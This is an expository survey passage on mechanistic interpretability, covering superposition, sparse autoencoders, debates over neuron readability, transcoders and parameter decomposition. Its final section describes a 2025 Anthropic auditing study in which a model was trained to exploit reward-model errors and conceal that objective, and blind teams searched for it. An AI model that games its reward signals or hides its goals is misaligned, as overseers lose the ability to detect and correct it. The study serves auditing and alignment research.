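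The earlier example of superposition had three features in two dimensions: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). An autoencoder with these three directions in its dictionary turns the activations (1, 0) into the list 1, 0, 0, and its decoder rebuilds (1, 0) exactly. The list is readable because each number represents one feature, whereas each of the two original coordinates mixed more than one. Researchers hoped to achieve the same in real models.

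The same example shows how the training objective can influence which features the autoencoder finds. When A and B are both present at full strength, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). Rebuilding them from A and B requires two active features, for a penalty of 2λ. A fourth feature pointing along (0.5, 0.87) would rebuild them by itself, for a penalty of λ. If A and B often occur together, training favours adding this feature even if the network never treats the pair as a unit.

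### Problems with learned features

In Anthropic's 2023 study, raters found the learned features much easier to interpret than the neurons. But an explanation based on features leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Researchers can measure this loss by replacing a layer's activations with the reconstruction and checking how much worse the model predicts. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at one layer usually made a language model predict as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the modular addition study, agreed with the general point but thought the conversion into computing power was hard to do well. He guessed that autoencoders could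 still be useful.

Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights as a null control. They scored the features in the usual automated way, in which a language model describes a feature from examples and then uses the description to identify other text that activates it. The scores were similar for trained and untrained transformers.

This is possible because an untrained transformer's activations still depend on its input text. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues think some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but that average scores often can't show whether an autoencoder has found them. They suggest that the text may already contain superposed features, which a random network preserves, or that the network may create or strengthen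 the superposition itself.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages. A simple linear probe on the raw activations worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of messages that were not in its training data. Probes that used only a few autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar messages. The team then made autoencoder research a lower priority. Autoencoders also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models.

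Researchers kept working on autoencoders after these results. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new kind of autoencoder, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, hosts a large set of autoencoders and transcoders (described in the next section) that Google DeepMind built for its Gemma 3 models. But the results weakened the case for replacing neurons with learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues then compared the two directly in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) and found that MLP neurons gave circuits as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough for a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

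### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

Cammarata had worked on the InceptionV1 studies that made superposition the leading explanation. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Cammarata publicly challenged that explanation on 15 October 2026 in an essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay argues that researchers misread the original examples and can study neurons directly.

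On this account, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and the fronts of cars share, as the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) explains. This can be tested the way Olah and colleagues tested curve detectors. If the claim is right, artificial V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car should activate the neuron. The V shape must also account for the neuron's response to cat legs, where its role is less obvious.

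The second example is the circuit that first illustrated superposition. In InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons that otherwise detected dogs. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the feature there and that later neurons would recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

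The most persuasive evidence comes from retraining. The last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons of smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while those of larger networks distinguished many kinds of car. Under superposition, smaller networks would be expected to pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons instead.

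This counts against superposition in these networks because the two hypotheses predicted different results. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to store far more unrelated facts than image classifiers do.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and gradually adds neighbouring ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only in its final state might conclude that it combined unrelated things.

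A determined analyst can find some relation between almost any two concepts, so this idea could be, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, too easy to vary. Saved checkpoints make it harder to invent a relation, because each new pattern should appear after the one it grew from. Cammarata followed neurons through training in this way. Even in the original InceptionV1 architecture, the least readable neurons were spreading into adjacent concepts.

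For language models, Cammarata gives a preliminary estimate based on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. It counts "poles" instead of neurons, for a reason that lies in the SwiGLU design. The activation of a SwiGLU neuron is

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

where g and u are the neuron's two lists of input weights and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. If g·x is 2 and u·x is −3, the activation is 1.76 × −3, or about −5.3. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed output vector w to the residual stream. A negative activation reverses w, so the same neuron can have one effect when positive and a different one when negative. Each sign is a pole.

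By this estimate, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the other 2–4%. Cammarata warns against relying on the exact numbers, since they depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation has to be before the analyst ignores it. For example, one neuron activates strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on topics including other voyages and steam engines. The tool also reported unrelated jobs for this neuron because it used only the preceding text, and in many of those cases the next word was "boat".

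The figure is therefore not directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023. The models differ, the tools are better, and an analyst who expects neurons to be readable may also group more things together.

### Silencing, describing and simulating neurons

Nearly four weeks later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), whose group also included Cammarata, published measurements on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts. A router selects a few of them for each token, and one additional expert, the shared expert, is always on.

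The researchers set out three results that would have been evidence that individual neurons are not readable. The neurons might have no identifiable role, respond strongly to things that no short description covers, or have descriptions too vague to predict anything. The table shows the main tests.

| Test | What the researchers did | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silencing | Set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero | The intact model | Loss rose by 2.9% |
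| Detection | Gave a judge model a description and asked whether the neuron would activate in a passage | Random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulation | Predicted the neuron's activations token by token from the description | The most ablation damage that could be restored | 73% recovered |
| Synthesis | Wrote text from the description to activate the neuron | The strongest activation in a corpus of 10 billion tokens | Stronger activation |

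In the silencing test, Tigges and colleagues chose which neurons to keep separately for each token. They kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts and left the shared expert untouched, so the model kept more of its neurons than the headline figure suggests (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*).

A 2.9% rise in loss is small but not negligible. If the original loss were 2, the new loss would be 2.058, and perplexity would rise from about 7.4 to 7.8. Bushnaq's warning also applies, because a small increase can correspond to a large amount of training when the loss is already low.

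Tigges and colleagues studied what neurons do by tracing which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later ones used it. They then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or had one with a much larger causal effect than the others. For example, one neuron's main mode concerned Colorado, and a rare mode concerned tornadoes. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

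Detection is the easiest of the tests to pass. Random passages seldom mention Colorado, so even the vague description "places in the western United States" would separate most Colorado passages from random text. Testing the neuron on passages about Utah would show whether it responds to Colorado in particular. Heap and colleagues showed that scores of this general kind can be as high for untrained networks as for trained ones, so a high score may not reflect what the network learned. Comparing the neuron with random directions in the same layer would help to rule this out. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute, but the 95% figure comes from a comparison with random text.

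The simulation test is more demanding because it connects a description to the model's performance. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.012, and a simulation could reverse at most 0.010 of that. A score of 73% then means that the simulated activations lower the loss by 0.0073, about 61% of the full increase. The score applies only where the neuron is strongly active. Another good test is to write text that activates the neuron more than anything in a huge corpus, since the description must then work on inputs that weren't used to form it.

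All these results are best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues have a reason to concentrate on those, because they found that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. But *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even neurons closely tied to one concept consistently respond to others, and that different concepts occupy ranges of activation that overlap little. A description based on the strongest activations could miss a concept that occupies a middle range.

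### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of this evidence starts from the text that activates a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, instead examines what each neuron contributes to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap translated the neurons' output vectors into words with the Jacobian lens (explained in a later section). They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

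One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs rather than by this shared output. An earlier automated description, based on when the neuron activates, did not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a useful test of superposition because a neuron's output vector is fixed apart from its sign and size. If the vector combined two unrelated concepts, the neuron would tend to add both whenever it was active. A neuron could still activate for several unrelated reasons, as long as the same output, such as "John", suits them all.

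It also suggests how a model could store more facts than it has neurons. The "John" neuron takes part in both facts, and other neurons can distinguish them. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

Superposition may still occur in the residual stream. The 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all add their output vectors to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension, so most of these vectors cannot be perpendicular to one another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition is likely in the stream and unlikely in the neurons. The argument is that compression is more necessary in the stream, while superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting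 the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. If so, the old hypothesis was partly right but applied to the wrong part of the network, and autoencoders may still be useful for reading the stream.

### Larger models use more neurons per token

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model, and inneratom-ai repeated the measurement in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every token passes through the same MLPs, and six were mixtures of experts. The study capped the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within that limit, rather than fixing the share of neurons to keep.

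In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew from about 37,000 to 1.3 million, so the number needed still rose sharply.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
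| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Some of the increase may come from the study setting its limit at 2.9% of each model's loss. Larger models start with a lower loss, so their limit is smaller in absolute terms. The limit is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3, but 0.058 for one with a loss of 2. This seems unlikely to explain a 20-fold increase, though repeating the study with a fixed absolute limit would settle the matter.

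The study also qualifies the result for Goodfire's model. When the shared expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, under the rule that Tigges and colleagues used. Ranking all the active neurons together requires keeping only 12% of them.

Part of the apparent clarity of expert neurons may also come from the router, which can send similar tokens to the same expert. The expert's neurons then process only a narrow range of text and look selective within it. inneratom-ai tested this in two mixture-of-experts models by sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The test did not include Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the objection may not apply there.

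The count of 286,000 neurons shows that reading a larger model's full computation for even one token requires many more descriptions, however good each one is. It does not show that any of the neurons is unreadable. Nor is it the size of a circuit for one behaviour, because predicting a token of ordinary text draws on grammar, topic, style and much else.

### Describing a neuron, following a circuit, understanding a model

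Much of the disagreement is about which claim the evidence supports. Substantial evidence now supports the claim that people can usefully describe most neurons, at least when the neurons are strongly active. Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. That criticism was fair in October, when the figures for language models were preliminary, but the November studies added interventions and numerical tests. The 90% estimate still needs independent confirmation, and inneratom-ai plans to test it.

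Neurons that can be described are not necessarily the best units for every purpose. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva take a middle position by building features from groups of neurons. These features stay tied to the network's own parts while allowing a concept to involve several neurons.

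To follow a circuit, an analyst must know what each neuron does and how the neurons combine. Even if 90% of neurons had one main function, a circuit of 100 neurons would still contain about ten that did not. The circuits of Arora and colleagues and the fact-recall experiments of Shone and Dunlap show that researchers can follow circuits for particular behaviours. Cammarata concedes that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

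The evidence for understanding a whole language model is much weaker. Cammarata claims to mostly understand the retrained InceptionV1, but makes no such claim about Qwen3-32B. In a model with a million neurons (two million poles), the 2–4% that nobody understands would be 40,000–80,000 poles. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the understood share of the best models' internals below 0.01% and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. There is no agreed way to calculate such a percentage, but Hilton's point holds even if the true figure is many times higher. Nanda called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the overall outlook for interpretability. IBTimes UK reports that Nanda also objected that the work stretches the word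 "readable" too far.

A model can also behave in ways that its ordinary text does not reveal. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) compares Goodfire's results with the field's original hope of anticipating harmful behaviour before anyone encounters it. Descriptions drawn from a corpus are least reliable for such unseen behaviour. For example, if the corpus had contained no text about tornadoes, nobody would have found the Colorado neuron's second mode.

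In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, steer models and find planted behaviour (covered in a later section). The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had found much the same for autoencoder features. But neurons need no labels and no second network, so an auditor can use them before knowing what examples to collect.

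## Splitting a language model's weights into parts

A description of a neuron or an autoencoder feature shows what is present inside the network, but not which weights produced it. Some researchers try to find this out by training a simpler network to stand in for each layer, and others by dividing the original weights into parts that they can study separately.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

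A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as a sparse autoencoder, and only a few of its units are active at a time. It learns to predict a layer's output from that layer's input, instead of reproducing the activations it receives. A per-layer transcoder replaces one MLP, while a unit in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

Each unit has one fixed input direction and one fixed output direction, so an analyst can calculate how strongly one active unit influences another. An attribution graph shows the active units for a single prompt as nodes and these influences as arrows between them.

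In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object that a transcoder has a different functional form from the layer it replaces. The transcoders in their comparison had up to about 32,000 units and replaced MLPs with 3,072 neurons and a different activation function. Such a replacement can compute things that the original layer could not, so similar outputs do not show that the computation is the same. An engineer also can't easily translate a finding about a transcoder unit into a change to the model's weights.

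### Parts that add up to the network

Parameter decomposition keeps the original architecture and rewrites each weight matrix as a sum:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each term u_c v_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix, called a subcomponent. It takes the dot product of the input with v_c and multiplies u_c by the result. Δ is the remainder after the subcomponents are subtracted from the weight matrix. A singular value decomposition has the same form, but its directions must be perpendicular, which limits their number. Subcomponents don't have to be perpendicular, so a 768 × 768 matrix can have 1,024 of them, which allows them to match concepts stored in superposition.

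The approach began with attribution-based parameter decomposition, which *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) tested on toy models. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), each component in this version was as large as the whole network, and for each example the method kept only the components with the highest estimated influence. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation the method needs and made it less sensitive to its settings. It also introduced the rank-one pieces and a second network that learns when each piece matters. Bushnaq and colleagues call their version adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

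The second network reads the model's activations and gives every subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at each token position. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay. A value of 0 means that removing it, wholly or partly, should leave the model's output unchanged. To test these values, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. An important subcomponent therefore always keeps its full strength, while an unimportant one can have any strength from zero to full.

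### Two parts that cancel

Switching off all the unimportant subcomponents together and checking that the output stays the same is too weak a test. For example, suppose a network has a single weight, 3, so it triples its input, and the training inputs are 1 and 2. Someone proposes that the weight is the sum of three parts: P = 3, which matters only for input 1; Q = 3, which matters only for input 2; and R = −3, which never matters.

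| Parts left on for input 1 | Total weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R | 3 | 3 |
| P | 3 | 3 |
| P and Q | 6 | 6 |
| P and R | 0 | 0 |

Q and R cancel, so removing both does no harm and the proposal passes. But the proposal only lists the training inputs, with a separate part for each. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that anyone could build such a list for a language model without looking inside it, and that the list would reproduce every training example but wouldn't explain anything.

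Removing only Q or only R changes the output to 0 or 6, which exposes the problem. VPD therefore requires that the unimportant parts be removable in any combination. Under this rule, Q and R count as important for input 1, and the simplest acceptable account is a single part with weight 3. The rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output for one text and another set does so for a second text, the two sets together should explain both outputs.

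### Five loss terms

Nobody can test every combination of thousands of parts, so two of the five loss terms used in training approximate the rule. The other three keep the explanation short and tie it to the original weights.

| Loss term | What makes it large |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | The output changes under the most harmful masks an optimiser can find |
| Stochastic reconstruction | The output changes under random masks |
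| Importance minimality | Many subcomponents are important at each position |
| Frequency minimality | Individual subcomponents are important at many positions |
| Difference from the weights | The subcomponents do not add up to the original matrices |

When the researchers trained with only random masks and no adversarial term, an optimiser could find masks that made the output worse than random guessing.

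The importance term sums gᵖ over all subcomponents and positions. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which raises the penalty on an importance of 0.1 from 0.01 to about 0.4. Small importances are penalized lightly at first, which makes training easier. Later, they remain only if they lower the rest of the loss enough to offset the larger penalty.

The frequency term multiplies each gᵖ by log₂(1 + S), where S is the subcomponent's total over the batch. A subcomponent that is fully important at 1,000 positions adds about 1,000 × log₂ 1,001, or 9,967, to the term. Two subcomponents that are each important at 500 of those positions add about 8,969 together, so the term favors the split. One rank-one matrix can perform two unrelated functions, one when its input points along v_c and another when it points the opposite way, much like the two poles of a SwiGLU neuron. The importance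 term doesn't favor separating these functions, since it totals 1,000 either way.

An adversary with enough freedom to choose masks would make even good decompositions fail. Suppose 1,000 inactive parts each add noise, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. The noise cancels, but removing only the negative half shifts the result by 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the optimiser keep each subcomponent's r the same across a batch of texts. Masks that exploit the noise in one text are then unlikely to do much damage in the others.

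### How much of the model survives

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed the 24 matrices in its attention layers and MLPs, which hold about 28 million of those parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they provided, about 10,000 ended up in use, and an average of 205 were important at any one token position.

The table shows how well the model predicts text without Δ. The last column gives the share of the original training it took to reach the same loss.

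| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, others at random strength | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The sum of the parts is a good copy of the model, but the 205 important ones alone perform only as well as the model did after an eighth of its training. Bushnaq had earlier criticised sparse autoencoders for losses of this size. The two methods' losses are not quite comparable, because VPD replaces all 24 matrices at once, while an autoencoder usually replaces the activations at one layer. The researchers say they could easily improve the results in the last two rows by training for them directly, but that a decomposition could then score well by cheating, as in the example with P, Q and R.

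The adversarial results are weaker. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and masked models' predictions, which is zero if they are identical, was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, deleting all the decomposed matrices gives about 67. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts from the model therefore ruins its predictions. The researchers suggest requiring robustness only to ablations that someone might want to perform in practice. That is reasonable for an engineer with a list of planned edits, but nobody has worked out how many search steps this standard corresponds to.

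Individual subcomponents are fairly easy to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several texts on which a subcomponent mattered and one on which it didn't, and asked the model to find the odd one out. When they ignored importances below 0.1, the subcomponents scored about as well on this test as the units of ordinary transcoders.

VPD can also divide attention layers, which has been difficult with transcoders. Many of the subcomponents it finds there span several heads. For example, one subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix together account for much of the second layer's tendency to attend to the previous token, which involves several heads. An analyst who studied each head separately would see only parts of this behaviour.

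### From "princess" to "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out why, Bushnaq and colleagues drew an attribution graph with subcomponents as its nodes. The influence of part A on part B is

(direct effect of A on B) × (activation of A) × (importance of A)

where the direct effect is a gradient that leaves out every path through other parts.

The strongest influences follow two routes. In the first, MLP parts in the first layer respond to "princess", and attention parts in the last layer carry the information that the subject is female to the position of "lost". Removing the last of these parts from the original model changes its top prediction to "his". In the second, MLP parts in the third layer respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

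The researchers also searched for the smallest set of parts that would still predict "her". The result depended heavily on whether the set had to withstand adversarial masks.

| How the other parts are treated | "her" with 6 parts | "her" with 150 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random strength | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial strength | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six parts lie almost exactly along the two routes and predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does. This is partly because the parts that favour other words are off. When an optimiser switches some of those parts back on, the six can't counteract them, so the six are an incomplete explanation.

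A second circuit supports the adversarial test more directly. The model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547 after an opening bracket and "u , v". Removing certain attention parts in the second layer from the original model lowers this probability to 0.015, so they matter. Removing the same parts from the pruned circuit lowers it to 0.021 under adversarial masks. If all the other parts are turned off instead, the probability stays near 1, and one would wrongly conclude from this simpler test that the removed parts don't matter.

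*Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says that this casts doubt on most circuits found by other methods, since few of those searches used an adversary. The doubt is fair when a circuit is claimed to be the whole mechanism. But a smaller circuit can still correctly show that certain parts are enough to produce an answer when nothing interferes. For instance, the six "princess" parts also work for "The lady lost".

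Even the larger circuit is incomplete, since 0.443 is below the original probability and the search for harmful masks took only four steps. The researchers traced the main routes but did not try to understand all 150 parts. The graph shows only how strongly parts influence one another on this prompt, not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

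### Changing a part by hand

An explanation that identifies what a part does should predict the effect of changing that part. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent in the third layer that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and mostly inactive when the same character has another use. They kept its input direction and replaced its output direction with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

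They measured side effects as the divergence from the original model's predictions, both on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon and on text in general. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank additions to a weight matrix, to make the same change while altering predictions on the surrounding text as little as possible. Adapters trained on ten examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit near emoticons but larger ones on text in general. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better on both measures.

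The researchers derived the edit from their explanation of the subcomponent, and it worked, which confirms what the subcomponent does. The edit is less impressive as engineering. The researchers chose the task because the model had a few parts devoted almost entirely to emoticons. Many behaviours may have no such parts.

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a later experiment at Goodfire, used the same decomposition to remove the model's German. AI agents ran the experiments. They first rescaled 16 relevant subcomponents, which often damaged French and Spanish as well. Most of these subcomponents had labels that referred to foreign languages in general, and only one had a label that mentioned German alone. Rescaling only that subcomponent reduced the model's performance in German to chance and left English, French and Spanish almost intact. This took about four tokens of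 German training text, compared with 32 for LoRA adapters, although the decomposition had already used plenty of German.

The labels showed why the first edit was too broad. But editing a single subcomponent still damaged the model's Italian, which the subcomponent's label gave no reason to expect. Further inspection indicated that the subcomponent was not specific to German. Short labels can therefore help in choosing an edit, but the edit's effects still need to be tested.

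### Are the parts better than transcoders?

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs with either transcoders or the important VPD subcomponents and measured how much the loss rose. The loss rose less with VPD than with standard transcoders for any given number of active units, under three ways of counting them. But VPD is trained to match the model's final predictions, which is closer to what this test measures than matching each layer's output, as standard transcoders are trained to do.

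The researchers therefore trained new transcoders on the final predictions. A transcoder in a later layer can receive either the original model's activations or activations that contain the errors of earlier transcoders, so the researchers trained and tested both versions.

| Method | Rise in loss with original activations | Rise in loss with earlier errors included |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
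| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

When transcoders are tested under the same conditions they were trained in, they are no longer at a disadvantage, and the best of them beat VPD. They fail badly when the conditions change, which suggests that they had learned to compensate for particular errors as well as to imitate the MLPs. VPD's stability is good evidence that its parts stay close to the original computation. However, VPD is trained on many kinds of partial ablation, including some that resemble both test conditions. Transcoders trained on a mixture of the two conditions might also have been more stable, but the comparison did not include any.

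VPD and transcoders also differ in feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one concept into many narrow variants. When the researchers increased VPD's capacity eightfold, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (they counted use differently here). The number of transcoder units in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary's size. This difference would be expected if the rule about removing parts in any combination prevents splitting.

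### Grouping parts into mechanisms

A single rank-one matrix is rarely a whole mechanism. Moving "female" from one word to the next takes several of them, from different weight matrices, so researchers need a way to group them. Bushnaq and colleagues group those that tend to be important at the same token positions. This method can't group parts that work at different positions, such as the query and key parts of an induction head.

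Another method uses curvature, grouping parts if small changes to them affect the output in similar ways. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* compared this method with grouping by co-activation on 20 decompositions of small networks with known mechanisms. Mayner had predicted that a curvature measure based on Fisher information would win. On a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is chance, co-activation scored 0.99, the Fisher measure scored −0.01, and K-FAC, another curvature measure, scored 0.25.

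Nobody knows the true groups in the 67-million-parameter model, so Mayner tested whether selected groups could restore a behaviour by themselves. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the selected co-activation groups closed 99.9% of the gap in the log-probability of "her" between the model with all parts off and the model with all parts on. The K-FAC groups closed 0.1%. Using the co-activation groups to compress the model also did less damage than using the K-FAC groups.

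Co-activation has an advantage in these tests because the importance values already contain the results of many ablations. In 27 artificial decompositions where those values carried no information about the groups, co-activation scored about zero, while the Fisher measure scored 0.36 and K-FAC 0.31. These tests favour co-activation when the importance values are good, but they don't show that curvature is useless for finding mechanisms.

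### Scale and cost

The published evidence for parameter decomposition comes from a very small model, although the researchers' post describes the method as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Decomposing the model took 400,000 training steps and about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train it. The transcoders in the comparison used 500 million tokens. Going by its published dimensions, the network that estimates causal importance has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Researchers can check this network's estimates by ablation, but they can't explain how it computes them.

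VPD did poorly in an outside test on a larger model. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one matrix in the middle of Gemma-2-2B and had a language model pick the odd one out among five texts for each part. The language model was right 20% of the time for VPD's subcomponents, which is chance, and 62% of the time for the parts found by the paper's own method. That method ties each part to a feature of the activations and learns from the matrix's own output instead of the model's final predictions. Adding the matrix's output to VPD's training signal only narrowed the gap.

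This test covers only single matrices. VPD also needs careful tuning for each new model, so a better-tuned run might have done better. Cao and colleagues' rival method omits the requirement that parts be separately removable, because it had mixed or negative effects on their results. The resulting parts are easier to read, but they lack the safeguard against accounts like P, Q and R.

Some mechanisms may be hard for VPD to separate at any scale, because it distinguishes parts by when they matter. According to the researchers' post, VPD can find a part that matters at almost every token, but it would have difficulty separating many such parts in the same layer.

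### Is there one right set of parts?

People who search for a network's mechanisms seem to assume that the mechanisms exist and that a good method would find them. If they are right, repeated runs of such a method should agree. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average similarity was 0.48 for output directions and 0.52 for input directions, where 1 means identical and untrained subcomponents score about 0.13. Whole rank-one matrices had an average similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. Standard per-layer transcoders agreed much better, at 0.81.

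The runs' results clearly have something in common, but they don't converge on a single list. Low agreement also weakens one of the tests for feature splitting. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in a small decomposition had several matches in a large one, compared with 57% of the units in a small transcoder. But subcomponents that rarely have any match will rarely have several, whether or not features split.

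Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that there may be a range of equally faithful decompositions, and they prioritize faithfulness over agreement between runs. This fits the XOR networks, where many explanations passed the same tests. If many decompositions are equally faithful, a claim about a particular subcomponent may hold for only one of them, while a claim about the route by which "princess" affects "her" could hold for all of them. The published circuits come from a single decomposition. Tracing the same predictions in the other runs would show which steps depend on how the weights were divided.

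## Finding behaviour that was planted in a model

When two runs of parameter decomposition disagree, nobody can say which is right, because nobody knows a language model's true mechanisms. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by fine-tuning a model to behave in an unusual way, then asking an auditor who doesn't know what they did to find out what the model has learned. Since the researchers know what they planted, they can check the auditor's report.

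Auditors are scored on identifying the planted behaviour, not on explaining the mechanism. An auditor may chat with a model and discover that it flatters its users, yet still know nothing about the weights responsible. An internal method therefore proves useful only if auditors find more with it than without it.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers investigate the model without knowing the objective. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the networks that rate a language model's answers during training. Anthropic first trained the model on documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit some of these errors and to conceal its objective. The finished model also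 exploited errors it had only seen described in the documents, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviours it was trained to perform.

The three teams that had both the model's weights and its training data found the planted objective. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose it, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the objective.

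This result doesn't show how much the internal methods contributed, because every team that had the weights also had the data. Anyone who searched the data for "reward model" could find the documents that taught the objective. Also, only one team had neither the weights nor the data, which is a very small control group.

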